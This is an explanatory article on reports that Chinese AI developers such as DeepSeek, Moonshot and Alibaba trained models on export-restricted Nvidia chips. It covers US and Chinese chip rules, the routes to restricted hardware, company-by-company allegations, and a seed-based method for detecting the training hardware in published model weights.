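# AI companies reported to have trained on export-restricted Nvidia chips

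## The restricted chips and the routes by which Chinese developers reach them

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI accelerators, the processors built for training and running AI models, companies may sell to China. Most of the chips at issue come from Nvidia, which dominates the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Since then, US officials, journalists and people inside the industry have alleged that several well-funded AI developers, most of them Chinese, trained models on Nvidia chips that the rules bar them from buying. The legal significance of these allegations varies considerably, because a Chinese company can get the use of a restricted chip in several ways, which US law treated very differently until November 2026.

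### What a developer gains from Blackwell

The relevant Nvidia chips come from two generations. Hopper includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to do arithmetic at once while constantly exchanging results. A developer with faster chips needs fewer of them for the same job, so it spends less on power and networking and loses less time to chips waiting for one another.

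Analysts compare mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The research institute Epoch AI bases this conversion on 8-bit operations per second. The figures in its *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s equal about 10,000 H100s. The measure leaves out memory, where the B200 is also well ahead of the H100.

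Black-market prices suggest that buyers care about more than raw speed. A person familiar with the trade told Reuters that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If the Blackwell server also holds eight chips, its asking price is roughly 1 million yuan per H100-equivalent, compared with 750,000 yuan for the H200, which has the same 8-bit speed as the H100. The one-third premium is rough because it rests on one person's reports of asking prices. It could reflect memory, faster links between chips, lower running costs or scarcity.

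### The US rules from October 2022 to May 2026

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

- October 2022: BIS began to require a licence for exporting to China any chip that passed thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. This stopped sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which had slower links and needed no licence.
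- October 2023: BIS dropped the test of link speed, as it explained in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and so caught the A800 and H800 as well. It kept the China-wide licence requirement of the year before, as the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). From 17 November 2023 a seller also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' units in other countries. Nvidia's next China model, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's computing power.
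- April 2025: the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 too. By then, Epoch AI reckons, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of them, equal to some 220,000 H100s. Washington eased the restriction in July.
- January 2026: BIS opened a path for the H200, which President Trump had agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The H200 meets both limits. The B200 meets neither.
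- May 2026: BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still needed a licence, and had needed one since 2023.

None of these steps allowed buyers in China to import chips of the B200's class. Even for the H200, the conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and they require applicants to give BIS a list of Chinese users who will access the chips remotely. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the US introduced a tariff on chips in the same performance range at the same time.

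### China's limits on imports

Nvidia reported in August 2025 that it had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter just ended, largely because of the US restriction. Fortune (2025) reported that its finance chief, Colette Kress, thought sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if "geopolitical issues" receded. Sales did not resume, because China had by then restricted H20 imports itself.

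The H200 has followed a similar but slower course. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The United States had by then approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including the internet companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited quantities. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, all for training, because it wanted firms to run their finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

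The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under import licenses that Chinese officials granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. These sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

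By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and was no longer shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). It also left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

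The stockpile and the sales figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters total less than $3.3 billion, or under $5,500 for each of 600,000 chips, and an H200 costs several times that. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the stock as sales to China, or the count is too high. Either way, as of the start of December 2026, Washington permits H200 sales, Beijing has approved no large-scale imports, and Nvidia has stopped shipping.

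### Four routes to a restricted chip

The most straightforward route is smuggling, which relies on diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export did not allow. Typically, a front company in a third country orders servers as if for its own use, and brokers forward them to China. Forwarding the chips without a licence breaks US export law, but Epoch AI notes that selling them inside China is not illegal, so vendors there can advertise fairly openly. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had also moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. A chip could therefore reach Hong Kong in compliance with US law and still enter the mainland without Beijing's approval.

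A Chinese company can also have a subsidiary abroad buy the chips and install them there. The legal status of this route was unclear for a year. BIS created the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign units in November 2023. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it moved the requirement into a new worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new compliance requirements. Exporters then had reason to ask whether the older requirement still applied.

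Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) reported that some US officials feared Chinese firms had bought Blackwell servers through foreign subsidiaries, legally and without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) relayed a claim that the number of chips ran to hundreds of thousands. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, BIS said it still enforced the 2023 requirement. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified rules in place since 2023.

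If BIS is right, an unlicensed purchase by a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia in, say, September 2025 broke the rules at the time. Exporters who read the May 2025 announcement differently have a decent argument, since an agency seldom needs to clarify a rule that everyone understood. From 31 May 2026, sellers could no longer claim that the rule was unclear. BIS did not press its interpretation against chips already in place. *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (Hogan Lovells, 2026) reads the guidance as letting data centers keep using chips that may have reached them without a valid licence, until further notice.

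Remote access means using chips in a foreign data center over a network. Before November 2026 this was the most clearly lawful way for a Chinese developer to use a Blackwell chip. Epoch AI described it in April 2026 as generally permitted, subject to restrictions on certain end uses and screening against sanctions lists. Within those limits, a data center could buy the chips in its own name and rent them to any customer.

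In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, as Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The warning rested on older controls against weapons and military-intelligence uses. Because it depended on what the supplier knew, it did little to stop a rental several contracts away from Nvidia. BIS set tighter terms for buyers of the H200, requiring them to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote users, as Morgan Lewis explained in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). BIS (2026) first imposed a licence requirement aimed at remote access itself in a rule released in mid-November. In that rule, BIS also made assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements,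 which Morrison Foerster called "significant but contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Buying chips under a US licence is legal under US rules as long as buyer and seller follow its terms. The H200 is the most powerful data-center accelerator that these licences cover, and they have been of little use because Beijing decides what enters the mainland. Chinese companies also buy weaker Nvidia products that US rules allow them to have. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

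### The engineers who flew to Malaysia

The best-documented example of renting abroad comes from *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report (Huang and Lin, 2025). In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. Their employer, which the Journal did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

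Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks, longer than the trip itself, refining the data and the training program, because they could hardly make large changes once the drives had left. The team later carried home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, and no chips crossed the Chinese border.

The company did behave as if it wanted to avoid attention. It had first rented from the same data center in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors tightened their audits of end users, the data center asked it to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might draw less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The engineers had packed all the drives together on an earlier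 trip, but this time they split them among four suitcases to avoid making Malaysian customs officers suspicious.

It is unclear whether anyone broke a rule. The Chinese company rented the servers, and so many intermediaries stood between it and Nvidia that Huang and Lin called the question of a violation "opaque". Malaysia's government began checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes the training data itself as "smuggled", though the Journal reported no law against bringing the drives into Malaysia.

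### What "trained on restricted chips" leaves open

Training on a restricted chip is not necessarily illegal. A report that a Chinese model was trained on Blackwells is consistent with smuggling, an unlicensed purchase by a subsidiary, or a rental in Johor that US law then allowed. For Hopper chips, the date of purchase also matters. A developer could lawfully buy H800s until the rules changed in October 2023 and keep training on them for years, although after the change nobody could sell it more without a licence. To show that the law was broken, an accuser has to establish where the chips were, when they got there, who owned them and what the seller knew, and evidence about the model alone is seldom enough.

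The end buyer is the company that finally uses the chips. The well-funded end buyers discussed here train large models with their own staff and capital. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek fit that description, whatever route their chips took. Brokers are excluded, however much money they handle, because they earn the difference between buying and selling prices and have no models to train. Some of their wealthy customers are excluded too. For example, Epoch AI cites a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

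Most smuggled chips probably pass through middlemen. Epoch AI's central guess is 82%, with a range from 57% to 96%, and every diversion case it knew of involved a middleman. An end buyer can set up its own shell company as the middleman, but if it buys from a broker instead, its name may never appear on an export document.

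## What officials, insiders and reporters have alleged, company by company

Brokers can keep an end buyer's name off the export papers, so most of what the public knows about particular developers comes from employees, dealers and officials who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously. In November and December 2026, reporters also cited loan filings and internal contracts. Most of the detailed allegations concern DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The reports on DeepSeek and Moonshot describe restricted chips in mainland China, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Far more documents cover Alibaba's dealings, but most of them concern renting chips abroad.

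### DeepSeek

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips that smugglers had brought into China. It cited six people with knowledge of the matter.

The six people said that data centers in countries that may buy Blackwells took delivery of the servers, which Nvidia or its partners installed and tested there. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved the hardware through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the systems in China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. The Decoder places the data centers in Southeast Asia, while Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) does not specify the countries and places the dismantling after an inspection by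 companies that develop server equipment. The dealers reportedly chose eight-chip servers because these are easier to transport and maintain.

Reporters called such sites "phantom data centers". Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of them and that it follows up any report of smuggling. It also called the allegations "far-fetched" (Alleyne 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*). Nvidia's lack of evidence does little to rebut the allegations, because if the scheme worked, Nvidia's records would have shown a successful installation, and only a later site visit would have revealed that the servers were gone.

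Nvidia also made a more general argument earlier in 2025, after the Financial Times reported on China's black market for its chips. It told Reuters that building data centers from smuggled products made no technical or financial sense, partly because of the limits on its service and support, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. The argument has some force, since a cluster of several hundred rebuilt servers would have regular faults and its owner could not call the manufacturer. But sellers in mainland China could hardly have asked such high prices for Blackwell servers in October 2026 if every buyer found this too inconvenient.

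DeepSeek also had a plausible motive for using Blackwell chips. It had experimented with Huawei's chips and reportedly struggled with their performance. The Decoder noted that Blackwell chips have hardware that speeds up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to cut running costs by having a model process only part of its input in full. This motive doesn't prove that DeepSeek bought the chips, since it would apply equally to renting them abroad.

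Many outlets carried the December story, but they all relied on The Information's six sources, so they count as one report. Another account came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model, expected to be released about a week later, on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond.

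Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) overstated these remarks by presenting them as the US government's confirmation of the earlier reporting. The official spoke eleven weeks after The Information's story and did not say how many chips there were or what route they took. The Inner Mongolia site was a new detail, which suggests that the government had its own information. Nobody outside the government can tell how good that information was, or whether some of it came from The Information's sources.

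The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. This makes the allegation harder to refute, because the absence of such traces would fit it as well as their presence. Any attempt to infer the hardware from a model's published weights has the same problem.

The disclosure came while Washington was arguing over whether to let Nvidia ship H200s to China, and opponents of the sales immediately used it. Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that it showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China. Saif Khan, another Biden-era official there, said that reliance on smuggled Blackwells revealed a severe shortage of Chinese chips, which H200s would relieve. An official who opposed the sales would have had a reason to talk, which does not make the claim false but is a reason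 to want the underlying evidence.

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest from any Chinese developer, and drew wide attention for its coding and reasoning. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a model made by the US company Anthropic. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

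Kratsios made the claim under his own name, unlike the official who spoke about DeepSeek, but press accounts of his post give no number of chips, seller or dates. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Kratsios also hedged about what the chips were for, which headlines such as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) left out.

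The two parts of Kratsios's claim differ in legal standing. In July 2026 a Chinese company could generally use chips in a Thai data center remotely without breaking US rules. Acquiring GB300 servers was far more likely to break them, but Kratsios did not say where the servers were or who had sold them. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. On the wider dispute, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*.

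A week later The Information reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that Moonshot had trained K3 with the help of two Chinese firms that had Blackwells in their data centers. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026) describes this as a way around both US export controls and Chinese import controls, which implies the chips were in mainland China. Neither firm had enough of them, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across separate data centers. Links between sites are much slower than links within one, so a developer would be unlikely to choose this arrangement if it could get enough chips in one place.

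On this account, Moonshot was a customer of the firms that held the chips, and someone else had brought them into China. That fits Kratsios's statement only if he used "acquired" loosely or if Moonshot also had other servers. The hardware in the two accounts does not quite match either. Nvidia mostly sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, while eight-chip servers normally carry the B200 or B300. Kratsios and The Information's sources may have been describing different machines, or he may have called one Blackwell product by another's name. The two accounts agree that Moonshot used Blackwells, and they seem to come from different people, though The Information's sources spoke after the accusation became public.

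The same Tom's Hardware article reports that Moonshot ran K3 for its users on H20s, which US rules allowed it to have, and ran short of them soon after the launch. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that Moonshot was also planning a much larger model, Kimi K4, and seeking more Blackwells for it. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company was looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe through neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI accelerators. According to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot had also arranged to use Blackwells in Indonesia, but dropped the $150 million deal when the US rule on remote access came out.

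Financing papers seen by Bloomberg, which surfaced on 10 November, are the only documents that tie Moonshot to particular restricted chips inside China. They show that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). That is about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going US rate. The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of drones. It had borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to buy the servers, and pledged both the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. Lingmeixin's supplier mainly sold alcoholic drinks, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

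Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the owner of the servers and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records, which could be concealment or the correction of a false entry. Moonshot's denial is plausible, because a small company that wants a large loan has an obvious reason to claim a famous tenant. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers and got no support from it, and Super Micro also said it did no business with them. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone held a US export licence.

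Even if the contract is genuine, it has little bearing on how Moonshot trained K3. Moonshot would have signed it after K3 came out, and 32 servers hold only about 256 chips, far too few to train a model of that size. The contract would show that a leading Chinese developer was willing to pay about four and a half times the US price for a few hundred Blackwells inside China.

### Alibaba and Megaspeed

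Alibaba got much of its foreign computing power through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and placed them in Southeast Asian data centers. Alice Huang controlled Megaspeed, which says she left in August 2025. US officials say she gave information to China's Ministry of State Security, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over reports of his relationship with her, and returned 11 days later.

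The New York Times described the arrangement that month, according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba would commit to being a customer of a regional company such as Megaspeed. Megaspeed used that commitment to raise money, bought the chips and installed them in data centers that others ran, where Alibaba and its customers could use them remotely. Two people described this general pattern to the Times. Five people told it that a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, built by the conglomerate YTL.

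Internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed support this description. They cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion, for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls on China. Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) Both entries amended an existing agreement under which Megaspeed supplied computing power.

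Both entries work out to about $3.45 million a system. An eight-chip server cost a few hundred thousand dollars through ordinary channels, so each system was probably a rack of 72 chips. If so, the 440 systems alone would hold about 32,000 Blackwells, several times what DeepSeek allegedly smuggled. The total could be higher, but adding the two entries could count some systems twice.

The matching price also suggests that Apex's deposit covered the full cost of the machines. Reuters had earlier reported that Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other suppliers about $4.2 billion for computing power in Southeast Asia. A customer that pays for the hardware in advance looks less like an ordinary tenant. Under the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign units, regulators could ask whether Megaspeed was in effect buying on Alibaba's behalf. Alibaba could answer that the deposits were refundable,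 that the contracts were for computing power and that Megaspeed kept the machines.

None of this amounts to smuggling. Reuters found nothing in the records to show that hardware reached China, and the records do not identify who finally used the computing power. Two of the people who spoke to the Times alleged smuggling, saying that chips meant for data centers of this kind sometimes went to China, but in Stanciuc's account they do not say that Alibaba received any. Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed's inventory, which Epoch AI reads as implying a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips in Malaysia, also concerns Megaspeed's conduct.

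On 23 November BIS put Apex and six Megaspeed companies on its Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), officials said the companies posed a significant risk of diverting advanced hardware to unauthorised users. Judging that a company poses this risk requires less evidence than proving that it diverted hardware. Alibaba disputed the listing and said Apex had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. It did not respond to Reuters about the contract records.

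Nvidia sales staff introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, according to three people cited in The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*. The introduction came months before the controls took effect, so it could not have violated them, whatever the staff expected.

The Times also reported that Alibaba co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou with strong ties to China's military. The newspaper could not establish whether the lab had used any of Megaspeed's chips. Alibaba called the report groundless and denied doing military work.

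### Servers in Chinese loan filings

Companies in China often borrow against their servers or lease them, and a central bank credit registry records the equipment. In late November 2026 Reuters found that firms linked to Alice Huang's family and associates had listed as much as $270 million of AI servers and modules there. Much of the equipment was at a large Shanghai data center that, according to Reuters, began as a partnership involving Tencent. Between May and December 2024, one of the firms, Century Litong, signed five leases covering up to 512 servers.

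This is the closest thing to an allegation against Tencent, and it is weak. Tencent holds about 10% of Century Huatong, the gaming company that developed the data center. A Tencent spokesperson said the investment was about gaming, Tencent had never owned or operated the data center, and others had used its name there without permission. The spokesperson also denied any commercial relationship with Megaspeed, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). Reuters had no evidence that Tencent bought, rented or operated the servers.

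The filings also don't list which chips the servers held, but one entry suggests they were Nvidia's Hopper chips. It lists 128 servers with eight processors each, 1,024 in all, and a computing power of 989 petaflops, or quadrillions of operations a second. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 1,024 of them would reach about 1,013 petaflops. The figures are close enough to suggest that someone took the number from the H100's specification. But the H200 and H800, also Hopper chips, have the same speed, and Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so the entry doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

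A week later, the New York Times identified the machines by comparing serial numbers in the filings, which do not mention Nvidia, with records on the websites of the server makers Super Micro and Gigabyte. The reporters traced nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Most had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwells, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Borrowers had registered many of the filings before December 2025, when President Trump decided to allow H200 sales.

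This evidence is better than an anonymous account because anyone with the filings could repeat the search. But a serial number identifies a machine only as it left the factory, and a borrower can pledge servers it does not have. Super Micro said it did no business with the companies. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. Nvidia did not respond.

The companies the Times named, Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng, run data centers. They are not known to train models, and the filings do not show who rents their machines. Some of the servers are in Inner Mongolia, but nothing in the Times's findings connects them to the US official's remark about DeepSeek.

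### INF Tech and other named firms

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, through an Indonesian telecoms company to INF Tech, a smaller Chinese AI developer, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. PC Gamer wrote that the chips had reached China, but the legal question depends on whether the racks themselves did. If they stayed in Indonesia, INF Tech was using them remotely, which US law then generally allowed.

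Some of the other firms supply developers and do not train large models themselves. Sharetronic Data Technology, which sells and rents AI servers, bought about 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. Bloomberg found the transactions in Chinese tax invoices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices show that 276 of the servers were Super Micro machines. They list the server models but not the exact chips, though every chip those models could have contained was subject to US controls at the time. It is not known where Sharetronic got the servers or which customers used them.

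Several investigations in September 2026 looked at supply routes. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, found that restricted chips were still reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. It also examined who owns a company, already under US scrutiny, that imported $4.6 billion of chips, which fits the description of Megaspeed. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, likewise put the trade in the billions of dollars.

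Asia Times reported that month that the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had been exporting Nvidia's most advanced chips through a gap in the Entity List rules. The subsidiary closely resembles Aivres Systems, a California company with ownership ties to Inspur, which Washington blacklisted in 2023. Aivres also appears in Megaspeed's records as a supplier. Reports that seem to concern separate cases may therefore share a seller, and adding up their chip counts could count some chips twice.

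No AI developer outside China is publicly documented as an end buyer of restricted chips. US rules also restrict sales to countries such as Russia and Iran, but every named developer accused is Chinese. One of the most prominent prosecutions to date, according to Fortune (2026), also concerns servers bound for China. Other names may be absent partly because of where investigators and reporters have looked.

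### Nvidia's account of its own sales

Nvidia sells the chips at issue and opposes a ban on advanced sales to China, so its denials deserve the same caution as officials' claims. Most of the denials are also narrower than they sound. Nvidia said that the firms in the Moonshot documents were not its customers. This was probably true, since Lingmeixin had bought from a drinks company, but it doesn't explain how the chips got from Nvidia to Qingyang.

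In his opening statement for a closed congressional interview on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed would divert them to China. His denial does not cover sales to customers that Nvidia did not suspect at the time. According to the Commerce and Justice departments, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang.

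When Nvidia called the DeepSeek allegations far-fetched in December 2025, it had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large Southeast Asian buyer under investigation for diversion. Nothing public connects DeepSeek's alleged chips to Megaspeed, but the case gave Nvidia reason to take diversion through overseas buyers seriously. On 30 November 2026, the day before the interview, Nvidia said that it would hire a chief compliance officer and begin requiring overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are.

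## Traces of the hardware in published model weights

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that does not rely on sales records or anonymous sources. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download. In six such models DePue found a hardware fingerprint, a numerical pattern that shows which kind of chip the developer first created the weights on, and all six matched Nvidia's Blackwell. The study, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, covers DeepSeek and Moonshot, which already faced allegations, as well as MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, and Ant Group, the payments company in which Alibaba holds about a third.

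### How a chip's core count gets into a model

Before training begins, developers give every weight a random starting value. An algorithm computes the random numbers from a single input called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so engineers can rerun an experiment from the same point. In PyTorch, the software library that most developers use for training, one command sets the seed for every processor, according to PyTorch's documentation. On GPUs, PyTorch uses an algorithm called Philox.

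A GPU fills billions of weights quickly by dividing the job among parallel threads. The seed and a thread's number determine the list of values that thread writes. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, compares the threads to a team of writers filling a long row of boxes. With 48 writers, the first fills boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40, the same writer puts the same numbers into boxes 1, 41 and 81.

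The general rule is short if one counts both weights and threads from zero. With N threads, the weight at position p gets its value from thread p mod N, the remainder on dividing p by N. N depends on the chip, because PyTorch runs 2,048 threads on each processor core when it fills a large array. (Nvidia calls these cores streaming multiprocessors.)

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
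| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

On an H100, thread 34,664 writes the weight at position 305,000 on its second pass through the array. On a B200, thread 1,896 writes it, also on its second pass, and on a GB200, thread 305,000 writes it on its first. One seed therefore gives three different values at that position. Under this rule, Hopper and Blackwell produce the same values only at the first 270,336 positions, less than 0.03% of an array of a billion weights. The chips can't be told apart from a small array, but in a large one nearly every starting value depends on the number of cores.

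### What survives training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Most end up far from their starting values, but some hardly change. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads as a unit. Developers usually reserve some tokens for later use. Because these tokens never occur in the training text, their rows stay almost exactly at their starting values.

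The other weights keep what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values. Even a weak relationship can be detected if there are many weights to compare. Statisticians use sigma to measure how far a result stands above random variation. For a correlation, the number of sigma is usually the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of values. A correlation of 0.01, too small to see on a graph, comes to 49 sigma over 24 million weights.

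To recover the fingerprint, DePue guesses a seed and a layout, generates the starting values they would have produced, and measures how well these match the published weights. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations. DePue then tested the best one, without further adjustment, on weights the search had not used.

This last step matters because a search that large always turns up a strong match by chance. The largest of n random draws from a bell curve is around √(2 ln n) sigma, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion draws. Unemployment Labs estimates that the strongest chance match would be about 8 sigma. The best match for each Blackwell model was at least 49 sigma, and one reached 1,385. Every test reported in the study came in at 20 sigma or more, so chance is not a serious explanation for any of these results. The figures don't address other kinds of error, such as a different chip producing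 the same layout.

The search also depended on developers choosing ordinary seeds. PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, about 18 quintillion possibilities, and 6 trillion guesses cover at most one in three million of those. Engineers tend to choose seeds like 42 or 1234, which a search soon finds. This search would probably have missed a seed drawn at random from the full range. *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Philox is open to practical attacks that need little computation, so a large seed may not protect a developer for long. Whether such attacks would work on weights that training has blurred is a separate question.

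### Checks against known hardware

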